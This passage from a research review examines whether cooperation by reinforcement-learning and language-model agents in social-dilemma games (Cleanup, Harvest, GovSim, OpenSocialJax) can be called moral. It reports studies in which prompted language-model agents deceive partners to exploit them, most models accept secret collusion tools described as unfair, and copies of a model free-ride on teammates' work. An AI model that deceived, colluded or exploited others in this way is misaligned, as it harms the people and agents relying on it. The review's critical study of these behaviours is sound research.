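2. The tall agent picks that fruit and drops it.
3. The short agent picks it up and eats it.

The researchers made helping a bigger sacrifice by placing a desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit. Nothing grows there, so the tall agent can't eat while it crosses. The agents trained with desert widths of 0 and the odd numbers from 1 to 15. The test used even widths from 0 to 20, so every width except 0 was new to the agents, and the three largest were wider than any in training. As in Melting Pot's tests, the researchers froze the networks, so the agents could adjust to a new width only through their memory.

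The three tall agents differed only in β, the strength of the guilt penalty from inequity aversion. At each step, the penalty was β times the amount by which the tall agent's smoothed reward exceeded the short agent's, with past rewards fading by 2.5% per step. Agent A had a β of 0.75, B had 0.5 and C had 0.25. The short agents had no added motive.

All three helped less as the desert widened. Agent A consistently gave more help than B as the cost rose, while C stopped helping entirely once there was an added cost. This ranking concerns only the first of the two criteria that Mao and colleagues set for concluding that one individual acts more morally than another:

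1. Its morally relevant behavior is less sensitive to rising cost.
2. Its morally neutral behavior still adapts to cost.

The researchers write that their agents varied only on the first criterion, but they had not yet tested the second. They therefore draw no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition.

### Does persistence show a moral motive?

The ranking follows almost directly from the reward formula. A fruit worth 1 point adds a total of 1 ÷ 0.025 = 40 to its eater's smoothed reward over later steps. While the tall agent is ahead, each fruit the short agent eats can therefore reduce the penalty by up to 0.75 × 40 = 30 points for A, 20 for B and 10 for C. An agent that simply maximized this reward would accept a loss about three times as large with A's formula as with C's.

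Mao and colleagues reply that their test requires no assumption about where a motive came from. They treat the three values of β as different innate tendencies, and they want a test that applies equally to people, however much of human morality is innate. This is a fair answer to the complaint that a built-in motive can't count. But the experiment then only checks whether the test ranks agents with known values of β in the right order, and it tells us little about how moral behavior arises. A fuller check would include an agent with a β of 0 and several training runs for each value, since the researchers trained only one tall agent per value.

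A penalty for being ahead is also not quite the same as concern for the short agent, since a tall agent could reduce the gap by eating less. By the same calculation, even agent C can lose up to 10 points in penalties for a fruit it eats while ahead, so going without fruit in the desert may reduce its training reward only a little.

A wide desert makes helping harder, but it can also hide the short agent from the tall one. The tall agent sees only nine squares ahead, so from the far side it can't see the short agent trying to pick fruit. It might fail to help because it doesn't know help is needed. The short agents also learned alongside the tall ones, and a short agent that seldom gets help has little reason to learn to ask for it. Some of the difference between A and C could therefore come from their partners. Showing the tall agent where its partner is, and swapping short agents between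 pairs, would test these explanations.

In the animal experiments that Mao and colleagues cite, persistence can be a sign of habit. An animal acting for a purpose stops when the reward loses its value, while one acting out of habit carries on. Widening the desert is different because it makes the fruit harder to deliver but no less useful to the short agent. An agent acting out of habit would still persist, though.

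The researchers address this problem with their second criterion, which an agent that ignores every cost would fail. They suspect that their own agents might do badly on it, because they doubt the agents would notice if the short agent were gone and change their behavior. An agent that kept crossing the desert to drop fruit when no one was there to receive it would be inflexible rather than kind.

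The researcher should choose a neutral behavior that is about as attractive as the apparently moral one when neither carries a penalty, and then raise the penalty for both by the same amount. If the tall agent crosses the desert for ten red fruits but won't cross it to deliver one yellow fruit, the comparison may only show that ten fruits are worth more than one.

The research on toddlers that inspired this world had a similar difficulty. *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) tested whether chimpanzees and 18-month-old infants would hand an experimenter an object that was out of reach. Both helped more often when the experimenter was reaching for it, and offering a reward made no difference. The researchers then retested the chimpanzees and infants that had helped, making the chimpanzees climb 2.5 meters and the infants get past obstacles.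 Both kept helping, but now just as often when the experimenter wasn't reaching. The researchers think the chimpanzees and infants had learned earlier that the experimenter wanted the object, but habit is another possible explanation.

A third experiment provided the missing control. Chimpanzees could release a chain that held a door shut for another chimpanzee. By the last two trials, they released it 89% of the time when there was food behind that door, and 39% of the time when the food was behind a different door that the chain didn't affect. Varying the need for help is at least as informative as varying how much the helper gives up, and it would be easy in a gridworld.

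An agent could pass both criteria without any concern for its partner. Suppose the designer rewarded the tall agent with 30 points for each yellow fruit it delivered. It would cross wide deserts to make deliveries and still respond sensibly to penalties elsewhere. The test measures how strong a motive is, but not what the motive is for. To find that out, the researcher could give the short agent plenty of fruit within reach and see whether the deliveries stop.

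Mao and colleagues accept that moral people also weigh costs, and claim only that a morally motivated agent should be less sensitive to cost than others. But their comparison sets no upper limit on the cost an agent should accept. If a crossing loses the tall agent eight fruits and gains the short agent one, an agent that still crosses ranks above one that stays, although the pair ends up seven fruits worse off. A utilitarian would prefer the agent that stays. The first criterion is therefore most convincing when the recipient gains more than the helper loses.

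*Direct cost does not impact on young children's spontaneous helping behavior* (Nielsen, Gigante and Collier-Baker, 2014) found no evidence that four-year-olds helped an adult less when helping meant missing out on a reward, although the researchers had expected they would. The children may have cared strongly about others, or they may not have considered the cost. Continuing to help despite a cost doesn't show which explanation is right, in children or in artificial agents.

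### Behavior, reasons or rules

Whether any result of such a test would justify the word "moral" depends on what morality is. Mao and colleagues base their approach on behavior because researchers can compare it across people, animals and machines. Human moral judgment often depends on intention, which may have no counterpart in an artificial agent. A network's inner workings are also hard to interpret, even with full access to them. People, too, judge one another's intentions largely from behavior.

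This is the most practical approach for sandbox worlds, and researchers who use it can still study what happens inside an agent. Ruzal and colleagues examined the rats' brains as well as their behavior. One region involved in reward, which is typically active in the standard test, was no more active than at baseline when the rats expected no contact afterwards. Behavior distinguished the two situations, and the brain measurements gave further evidence that the motives differed. Behavior can also be too narrow a measure when it consists only of answers, a concern that Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar raise in *Beyond Verdicts* about tests of whether a language model's moral judgments match people's.

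Many philosophers think that moral conduct requires acting for the right reasons. *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (Sandis, 2021) distinguishes the reasons why something happens from the reasons for which someone acts. If a student oversleeps and misses a lecture, oversleeping explains the absence but wasn't the student's reason for staying away. Similarly, the penalty in the tall agent's reward explains why it crosses the desert, but it doesn't follow that the agent's reason for crossing is that its partner is hungry, as a person's might be.

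*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) describes a moral agent as one that can act from moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. This requires four capacities: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Semler argues that none of them requires consciousness, so a machine could in principle have them all. Others Semler discusses disagree, including Carissa Véliz, who calls algorithms "moral zombies" because they feel nothing.

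By Semler's standard, toddlers can act but are not yet moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. If so, passing a test modeled on toddlers isn't enough to make an artificial agent a moral agent. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* adds that moral reasoning involves standing back from one's motives and being able to ask whether acting on them would be right. The utilitarian agent in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* maximizes the sum of two payoffs, and it has no way to show that it could question this goal in a game with only two possible moves.

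The reasons view sets a standard that probably no experiment in a world this simple can meet, but it suggests a useful test. Semler notes that having a concept may require being able to apply it in new combinations. An agent with a concept of need should therefore respond when its partner is stuck behind a wall, even if it has only seen a partner short of fruit. If it helps only after its partner fails to pick fruit, it has probably learned a much narrower rule.

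On another view, morality consists of the rules that hold a society together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces an influential version to the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who saw morality as people carrying out their society's rules. By this account, agents' goals don't matter, and the groups that settled on a berry color and punished agents for planting other colors came closer to having a morality than Mao and colleagues' agents, because no rule required the tall agent to help.

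This view fits the experiments on norms well, but under it a taboo on a harmless berry is as moral as a taboo on a poisonous one. Researchers can use it to identify the rules a group lives by without deciding whether those rules are good. Researchers who use "moral" in this sense should say so, since most readers will take the word as praise.

### When cooperation is wrong

Cooperation can be wrong when it harms people outside the game. Suppose two sellers face the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, and cooperating means keeping prices high. If both cooperate, each earns 3 instead of 1, a joint gain of 4. If their customers lose 10 as a result, their cooperation does more harm than good. It would still count as a success under the payoff conditions for a social dilemma, because those conditions include only the players' payoffs.

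Cooperation has also harmed outsiders in sandbox worlds. Two of Baker's agents shut a third out of the food, and some Melting Pot contest entries attacked everyone but their teammates. These agents were loyal and well coordinated, and an agent in such a group might even pass the cost-insensitivity test by continuing to help its ally at great loss to itself. Before calling a pattern of cooperation moral, researchers need to measure its effects on everyone, including those who had no part in it.

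### What each level of evidence permits

People readily see minds in things that move. *Conveying Intention by Motions With Awareness of Information Asymmetry* notes that people can see minds even in geometric shapes that seem to pursue a goal, and that artificial agents share many of the features that prompt this. Names such as "guilt-averse agent" encourage it further, although they describe only a reward formula.

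Terms for helpful behavior also vary in meaning. According to *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* (Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues, 2016), a prosocial act is usually defined as a voluntary act that benefits another, and an altruistic act also has an immediate cost to the actor. Most researchers define both by costs and benefits alone, but some also require concern for others. Batson (1993), in *Experimental Tests for the Existence of Altruism*, defines altruism solely by its goal, as motivation whose ultimate aim is to increase another's welfare. A paper that calls its agents altruistic should state which meaning applies, or use plainer words.

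The claims below become stronger from top to bottom, and each needs the evidence for those above it as well as its own.

| Permitted wording | Evidence needed | What could still explain the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| "Cleaned more" | A count of cleaned tiles, compared with other agents or another condition | Chance actions, habit or self-interest |
| "Benefited the others" | The others earn less when the experimenter reruns the episode without the cleaning | The agent may have cleaned only to get apples for itself |
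| "Helped at a cost to itself" | The agent would have earned more over the whole episode by not cleaning | It may have failed to learn what pays |
| "Helped in response to need" | It helps more when others need it than when the same act is useless to them | It may have learned a narrow cue that brought it reward in training |
| "Was motivated to help" | Help continues as its cost rises, comparable neutral behavior drops off, and controls rule out other rewards for the act | It may still lack moral concepts or reasons |

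The evidence supports saying that agent A "helped more often than agent B as the desert widened". It doesn't yet support saying that agent A "was motivated to help", because the experiment had no neutral behavior for comparison and no condition in which help was useless. Researchers who wrote the reward themselves can also report, more precisely, that agent A trained with a penalty for getting ahead of its partner and kept delivering fruit at distances where an agent with a third of that penalty had stopped.

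## Placing language models in the same worlds

A language model reads and writes text, so it can act in Cleanup only through a harness. Researchers' choices in writing the harness can make the same model look cooperative or greedy.

### What the harness decides

Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, put agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into Melting Pot's Commons Harvest. The researchers first planned to show the models the map as a grid of symbols, but the models struggled to work out where things were, so they were given sentences listing each object's coordinates and the tree each apple belonged to. The agents chose multi-step actions, such as going to a certain square, and the software carried out each step.

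This translation gives the language model some information that a network trained from scratch has to learn, such as that nearby apples form a patch. It can also leave information out. The harness passed on only the ten nearest observations, so an agent beside a large tree might not know how many apples were left on it.

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) showed all four agents the entire grid in their text version of Cleanup, so an agent can always see who is shirking. But a game lasts only 30 steps, which leaves little time for agents to benefit from cleaning, and the beam freezes its target for 5 steps, whereas in Melting Pot it removes the target for 50.

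Most harnesses also explain the rules. In the orchard that Guo and colleagues built for OpenSocialJax, the prompt includes the rule that a patch eaten bare produces nothing for the rest of the trial. Perolat and colleagues' agents could learn this only from experience. The prompt may therefore lead a language model to spare a patch. If the model strips one anyway, the reason can't be that it wasn't told the rule.

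An agent can't respond to a partner's habits without memory of earlier trials, but memory can also preserve a mistake. If an agent writes down that cleaning is a waste of time, it may never clean again and so never find out that it was wrong.

Letting agents talk can help or hurt. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) used a text-only game in which four agents, all running on the small model Gemma-3-12B, choose each round whether to clean or harvest. Prompts told some agents to be benevolent and others to deceive. Without messages, one deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 3.76 points per round, and its partners earned 2.14 each. With messages, the deceiver earned 7.13 and its partners 1.38 each. The group's total rose from 10.2 to 11.3, so talking would seem to have helped if judged by the total alone.

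Messages helped honest agents in the same study's two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent could stop cooperating with a partner that cheated. Each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite, so agents sometimes defected by accident. When both had just defected, a neutral agent went back to cooperating 22% of the time with messages and 9% without.

Mosquera and colleagues told some groups of three agents to be cooperative and others to be selfish, and gave a third set no personality. Over ten runs of each kind, the cooperative groups earned the least. Their agents were reluctant to fire the beam, which was the only way to stop another player from stripping a tree. But agents moved toward the last apple on a tree about equally often whatever their personality. The instruction to be cooperative evidently made agents less aggressive without making them harvest more carefully.

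Zeng and Rudzicz tested wording more directly by offering twelve models a secret advantage over the other players, such as a private channel to one partner. Ten models accepted at least 98% of the time, even though the offer called the advantage unfair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused. When the researchers described the same channel neutrally, Claude accepted it every time and Qwen 58% of the time. Claude had also refused tools that were open to every player, so its original refusals were weak evidence of a concern for fairness.

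### OpenSocialJax: hidden rules and repeated trials

OpenSocialJax, released in October 2026, tests newer models and hides some of the rules. Guo and colleagues formed teams of five copies of one model. For each of three seeds, a team played five trials of up to 400 steps. Each seed had its own map and hidden rules, which stayed the same across the five trials. The eight models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B.

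In OpenCleanup, waste comes in five colors and three shades. An agent has to lighten dark waste twice before anyone can clear it. To make a tool, an agent picks up two parts in order. There are four kinds of part, so there are 16 possible pairs. Only seven pairs do anything, and those seven change from one episode to the next. There are 16 × 15 × … × 10, or about 58 million, ways to assign the seven effects, so a model can't have memorized the answer from its training text.

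In OpenHarvest, apples have five colors and pass through three stages of ripeness. The stage determines how many points an apple is worth and how fast a new one replaces it. Both rules are hidden and differ by color. In one recorded episode, a blue-green apple was worth 1 point unripe, 0.25 ripe and 0.5 overripe.

The prompt tells each agent that only its own score counts. Agents can't talk to one another or see one another's scores. Each agent keeps notes and, after each trial, condenses them into a short list of lessons for the next one.

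Most teams improved sharply after the first trial of OpenCleanup. Claude Opus 5.5's agents spent 31% of their steps exploring in the first trial and 1% in later ones. They got their first apple at about step 157 in the first trial and about step 47 in later ones.

### Fewer agents clean the river

Guo and colleagues measure how widely a team shares the cleaning with the effective number of cleaners:

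$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Here s_i is agent i's share of all the waste the team clears. If all five agents clean equally, the effective number is 5. If one agent does 0.6 of the work and the other four do 0.1 each, the squared shares add up to 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40, and the effective number is 1 ÷ 0.40 = 2.5.

This number fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest of the eight, which was still learning how to make the tools. A fall can mean that the agents are dividing the work sensibly or that some are free-riding, so the researchers also measured total cleaning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept both their cleaning and their returns high, which points to specialization. Both GPT-6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek cleaned and earned less in later trials, which points to free-riding.

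The agents' notes show how free-riding can begin. After the second trial of one episode, a GPT-6-Luna agent wrote, "I ate 39 apples without firing or entering the river." Another copy of the model on the same team recorded that it had cleared 49 cells and eaten nothing. The first agent concluded, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

This reasoning is sound for an agent told to count only its own apples, as long as the others keep cleaning. It fails when several copies of the same model reach the same conclusion. Guo and colleagues add that an agent sees only its own apples and may credit them to its harvesting rather than to the cleaning that made them grow.

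Both agents ran on GPT-6-Luna with the same instructions, but one only ate and the other only cleaned. Recording only one of them would have given a misleading picture of how the model behaves.

### Every team empties the orchard

No team kept the OpenHarvest orchard alive for a full trial. Teams of the GPT and open-source models stripped it early every time. Claude Opus 5.5 agents kept it alive much longer. After the first trial, one of them wrote, "Never take the last 3 of a patch," and the orchard lasted longest in the second trial.

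From the third trial on, almost all of Claude's agents decided that restraint wasn't worthwhile. One, playing against four copies of itself, wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do." This is close to fear as defined in the payoff conditions, because each agent gave up on restraint when it expected the others to take whatever it left.

Whether the agents knew the hidden rules mattered less than whether they used them. The last column below is a rough count of the apples each agent ate, calculated by dividing its return by the points per apple.

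| Model | Payoffs known by the end | Apples eaten at the best-paying stage | Points per apple | Return per agent | Apples per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 | 16 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 0.62 | 8.9 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 37% | 0.61 | 8.4 | 14 |

Claude's agents earned about 50% more than DeepSeek's but ate only about two more apples each. Most of the difference came from picking apples at the right stage. A high return in OpenHarvest is therefore weak evidence of restraint, and how long the orchard lasts is a better measure.

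### One of each in a mixed team

Guo and colleagues also built teams from five different models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol, GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen3.8-27B. In OpenCleanup, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. Claude's agent wrote "D never cleans" and then named the kind of waste it would clear itself. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team. But the models that cleaned least gained the most, and Claude earned far less than it had on the all-Claude team.

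In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped restraining its harvesting. Its return fell to the level of the other models, and the orchard ran out as fast as it did for teams made up of those models. One agent wrote, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." Another had tried firing at the worst offender, without success.

Guo and colleagues describe Claude as a cooperator that contributes to the public good in one world and gives up in the other, but self-interest could explain both results. The Schelling diagram for OpenCleanup showed that even a selfish agent does better by cleaning if nobody else will, since one agent can make apples grow by cleaning. In the other world, one agent can't save an orchard that four others are stripping. An agent that cared only about its own apples might therefore clean in the first world and eat fast in the second.

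Claude's low return in the mixed team shows that the others exploited its work, but not that Claude would have earned more by stopping. Researchers could test this by rerunning the same episodes with an agent in Claude's place that only harvests. If that agent earns more, Claude gave up reward by cleaning.

Three seeds are also very few, since one of two equally good models would beat the other on all three a quarter of the time. The models ran with different amounts of reasoning (DeepSeek, for example, had its reasoning mode off), so the ranking partly reflects differences in settings. The general patterns are more secure because cleaning became concentrated for seven of the eight models and the orchard ran out for all eight, although every model faced the same three sets of maps and rules. The mixed-team results are the least secure because they come from a single combination of models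 over three episodes per world.

### People in the same orchard

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 agents in Commons Harvest. Each person steered a figure with the keyboard and saw only the nearby part of the map. The researchers told participants to collect as many apples as they could and warned them that a tree disappears once someone takes its last apple. Software turned the GPT-4 agents' view into a grid of characters and then into a short description.

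Both kinds of group shared six trees with a bot that harvested greedily. The researchers also removed apples at one, two or three points in each episode, taking each apple with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. They took no apples from trees that had only one left. Each group played all nine combinations.

People left more apples and trees than the GPT-4 agents did, whether or not the groups talked. The GPT-4 groups typically used up all the apples before step 250. Only people then played a harder version, with 1,000 steps and slower regrowth, and on average about 60% of the trees survived.

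The main measure is a resilience score, which compares apples available, trees standing, equality and how regularly the players eat with a common baseline. A score of 1 should mean that a group matches the baseline, but the printed formula counts the length of each phase twice, so an exact match would not score 1. The researchers presumably meant to use averages. The apple and tree counts don't depend on this formula and support the same conclusion.

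Talking made little difference to people, who already did well. It helped the GPT-4 agents considerably, but not enough to match people. Both groups mostly exchanged information about what they could see and seldom proposed plans or made agreements. The GPT-4 agents may therefore have benefited more from learning what others could see than from making agreements.

The experiment found a large gap in results between people and GPT-4, but we can't tell from it whether people cared more about the group or simply played better. People saw the map directly, while GPT-4 worked from a summary. GPT-4 was also an old model by late 2025. The newer models in OpenSocialJax also emptied their orchards, even though they faced no greedy bot or sudden losses. However, OpenSocialJax used different rules and had no human players.

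### GovSim and its successors

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), and much of the work on language models and shared resources goes back to it. In the simulation, which has no map, five copies of a model share a lake. Each month, every copy names how many tons of fish it will catch, and then they discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100 tons, and the lake collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. Two other versions replace the lake with a pasture and a polluted river but keep the same arithmetic.

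A full lake can sustain a catch of 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. If each agent takes 12 instead, the first month leaves 40 tons, which double to 80, and the second leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons and empty the lake. Agents can therefore ruin the lake by each overestimating the safe catch by only 2 tons.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models over 12 simulated months. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource to the end in 53% of runs, while many models exhausted it in the first month. When a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit joined a group of GPT-4o agents, the share of runs in which the resource lasted fell to 33%. In a separate test on the stronger models, agents overused the resource by 22% more when they couldn't talk to each other.

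Temptation doesn't explain all of these failures. When Piatti and colleagues asked single models to choose a sustainable catch, with no group to compete against, even the best model did so at most 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also sustained the resource for longer. Stronger models tend to do better at most things, so the correlation doesn't prove that poor arithmetic caused the collapses. But a model that can't find a safe catch alone is unlikely to find one in a group.

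The researchers also tried a hint based on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), agents deciding how much to harvest are told that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, the resource will shrink next month. With the hint, the resource lasted four months longer on average. But the hint includes the calculated limit as well as the moral idea, so the agents don't have to work out the limit themselves. Testing the hint without the number would show which of the two helped.

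Later studies changed the institutions. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) notes that every agent in GovSim had the same role and the same right to fish. The paper's simulation instead lets one agent seize whatever is left of the shared pool. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round to survive.

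When the lake could supply 50 units a round, nobody starved in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% of runs with them. This is weak evidence that laws help, because the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.21). When the supply fell to 28 units, enough for four agents, groups with laws avoided starvation in only 2.5% of runs. Agents often proposed expelling a member but usually voted the proposal down.

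Rehm then tried two remedies for the scarce lake. Each raised the success rate to 27.5% (11 of 40 runs), but a reader who cares how a group treats its members would judge them very differently. When the agents were allowed to reason at length, the group had expelled someone in all 11 successful runs. When the group was given savings at the start, all five members survived in 10 of the 11 successful runs.

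The agents' votes also depended heavily on how the choice was presented. An expulsion law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal would come later. Adding one sentence to the prompt could raise an agent's approval of its own removal from 2.5% to 91%. These results support the argument in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) that evaluations should specify the setting and not treat cooperation as a stable property of a model.

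### Models that write the players' program

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write a program to play the game instead of playing it themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were asked for one Python function to control all ten agents in Cleanup or Gathering. The function can read the entire state of the world. The model revises its code three times, each time after receiving test results.

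The kind of feedback mattered most in Cleanup, where a low average reward could mean that too few agents were cleaning or too many, and the two problems need opposite corrections. Gemini's programs earned 1.79 points per step for the whole group when its feedback was only the average reward, and 2.75 when the feedback also included measures such as equality and sustainability. The ranges across runs overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A simple Q-learning baseline earned −0.16.

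In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (May 2026), a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, improved the first model's instructions, feedback and tools. The researchers gave Opus one of two goals, to raise the group's total reward or to raise the reward of the worst-off agent. The table gives averages for Cleanup programs that Gemini wrote.

| Goal | Group reward per step | Equality | Return of the worst-off agent |
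|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Best result for the worst-off | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |

With the first goal, the programs kept some agents cleaning all the time, and each use of the cleaning beam takes a point from the agent in this version. With the second, three of the four runs made agents take turns. A rule of the following kind is enough:

$$(\text{agent number} + \lfloor \text{step}/T \rfloor) \bmod n$$

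Suppose there are ten agents (n = 10), shifts last 100 steps (T = 100), and an agent cleans whenever the result is below 3. Then three agents are cleaning at any time, and over 1,000 steps each agent cleans for three shifts and harvests for seven.

These scores show that models can plan well for a group, but they don't show restraint under temptation, because one program controls every agent and no agent can decide to stay in the orchard. An agent that finishes with −211 would have scored higher by standing still, if it had been free to choose and nobody had fined it. Researchers could test cooperation in this setup by having a separate model write each agent's program to maximize only that agent's reward.

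### Do they fail for the same reasons as trained agents?

Both language models and agents trained from scratch leave rivers dirty and orchards bare. In Cleanup, the causes are partly different. SocialJax's self-interested agents earned nothing, probably because they never discovered what cleaning was for. Language models read its purpose in the prompt, and most teams were cleaning within the first 70 steps of their first trial. Their later decline is closer to that of the agents Willis and colleagues had already taught to clean, which left the river once apples appeared. In both cases, an agent's own reward makes harvesting look good without showing what the cleaners contributed. The trained agents store this lesson in their network weights and the language models in their notes.

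The GovSim models of 2024 failed in almost the opposite way to the agents trained in the orchard. Perolat and colleagues' agent learned to conserve apples when it was alone, but twelve agents together overharvested. The GovSim models usually couldn't choose a sustainable catch even alone. Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026 is closer to the trained agents, since it began with a rule for preserving patches and dropped it because of what others did.

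The agent might have eaten just as fast whatever it had written, though, so the note doesn't prove what caused its behavior. Researchers could test this by editing the notes between trials, for example replacing "Eat fast" with the earlier rule about the last three apples, and checking whether the orchard lasts longer. They could also put a single model in OpenHarvest, as Perolat and colleagues did with their learner. If the model empties the orchard even when alone, poor planning is at least part of the problem.

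Language models also make mistakes that trained agents probably wouldn't. The cooperative agents that wouldn't fire at an overharvester seem to have applied the ordinary human sense of "cooperative", even though firing could protect the trees. Trained agents in Harvest lacked this constraint and learned to fire more and more.

Some models even cooperate when there is nothing to gain. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ends up below 120, a disaster wipes out everyone's savings with a known probability. An equal share is 2 units per round. When the probability is zero, a player who pays that share finishes with 20 units instead of 40 and protects nobody. Most models still paid roughly that amount. Several could rank the choices correctly when asked separately, but they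 didn't change what they paid. An agent trained on its own reward would have an incentive to learn to pay nothing.

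## Training language models in social dilemmas

In the previous experiments with language models, rewards did not change the network's weights. Other researchers train the model itself with reinforcement learning, so their work is the most similar to research on agents trained from scratch. The kind of reward that taught those agents to strip an orchard now updates a network already trained on a lot of writing about fairness and greed. Researchers can compare the model's behavior before and after this training to see which habits remain.

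Such an experiment can show different things depending on whose reward the model trains on. Training on the team's total reward removes the incentive to free-ride, so the experiment tests only whether the agents can learn to work together.

### Seven small models in Cleanup and Harvest

In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained four models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters, two from the Qwen family and two from Gemma. Seven agents played either Melting Pot's Cleanup for 150 steps or a version of Commons Harvest for 400. In that version, each of the six apple patches keeps regrowing as long as at least one apple is left.

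The researchers first asked an untrained Qwen3-4B to pick one basic action at a time. In Cleanup, it fired the cleaning beam in 95.8% of 5,250 decisions and never turned. At one recorded step, an agent fired west into the sand while the only visible waste was to its north. Reinforcement learning raised the share of cleaning-beam actions to 98.4%. Training can strengthen only actions that a model sometimes takes, so it had no turns toward the waste to reinforce.

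The agents therefore chose from a menu of short tasks, such as "clean dirt @ (4, 5)", which ordinary software carried out. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the tasks from the game's source code. Agents then picked tasks at random, and an automatic procedure looked for conditions under which a task had failed at least five times and never succeeded. The menu hid a task whenever those conditions held. The letters labeling the tasks were reshuffled at every decision, because the models tended to pick whichever task was labeled A.

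The training method is a multi-agent form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. One round works as follows:

1. The seven agents play four episodes. They share one frozen language model, but each has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that training can change.
2. The researchers count all the apples the team ate in episode k. This total, R_k, is the only reward.
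3. They compare each total with the average μ and standard deviation σ of the four:

$$\hat A_k = \frac{R_k - \mu}{\sigma}$$

4. Each adapter shifts so that its agent's choices in above-average episodes become more likely, and those in below-average episodes less likely. Two limits keep each update small and the model close to its starting point.

Suppose the four episodes yield 60, 80, 100 and 120 apples. The average is 90 and the standard deviation about 22, so the episodes score −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Every choice in the best episode is reinforced with the same weight of 1.3, whether the agent that made it was eating, cleaning or standing idle. If all four episodes yield no apples, there is no difference between them to learn from, which is another reason training on basic actions failed.

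The table gives the team's apples per episode after training, with the standard deviation over five training runs. Without training, every model scored 0 in both worlds.

| Model | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 93 ± 13 | 85 ± 7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 106 ± 51 | 98 ± 7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 60 ± 39 | 100 ± 16 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 69 ± 42 | 116 ± 12 |

Those zeros exaggerate the effect of training in Harvest, because the untrained models had no menu. With a slightly earlier version of the menu, an untrained Qwen3-4B still collected nothing in Cleanup but collected 77 apples in Harvest. The gain in Cleanup therefore came from training, while the menu accounts for most of the 85 apples that the trained model collected in Harvest.

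In the one Cleanup run that the researchers examined for roles, three agents ate, three cleaned and the seventh hardly moved. Nobody had assigned these jobs. When all seven agents shared a single adapter, they behaved alike and averaged 0.1 apples. (The eaters' reported counts of 57 to 60 apples each add up to nearly twice the average score, so they come from an unusually good episode or cover more than one.)

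This is a real division of labor, but the cleaners gave up no reward by leaving the apples to others, because an apple eaten by a neighbor earned them the same reward as one they ate themselves. Mao and Perrault call Cleanup a classic social dilemma. The environment is one, but because their agents shared a reward, they faced a coordination problem.

The same goes for Harvest. Untrained agents with the menu had emptied all six patches by about step 200, while the trained ones kept two or three alive to the end. Roughly two of the trained agents harvested while the others waited. The researchers describe this as restraint without reward, since the apple count rose only from about 77 to 98 in that test. But a surviving patch adds to the team's total, and an agent that waits gets full credit for what the others eat. This split resembles the arrangement Willis and colleagues found would have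 been best under fully shared rewards, with most agents idle in a corner.

Their more general warning, that a rising reward doesn't prove cooperation, holds up well. They also trained pairs of cooks in the game Overcooked. In a kitchen where either cook could make soup alone, one did most of the work and the other chose to wait 72% of the time. In a second kitchen, where the cooks had to pass ingredients across a counter, the trained pair delivered 7.6 soups per episode, but neither cook delivered any alone. Running each agent alone is a simple way to check whether its partner contributes anything.

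The obvious next experiment is to keep the menu and the adapters but reward each agent only for the apples it eats. Nobody knows yet whether three of the seven agents would still clean, but results from simpler games suggest they would not.

### Training each model on its own reward

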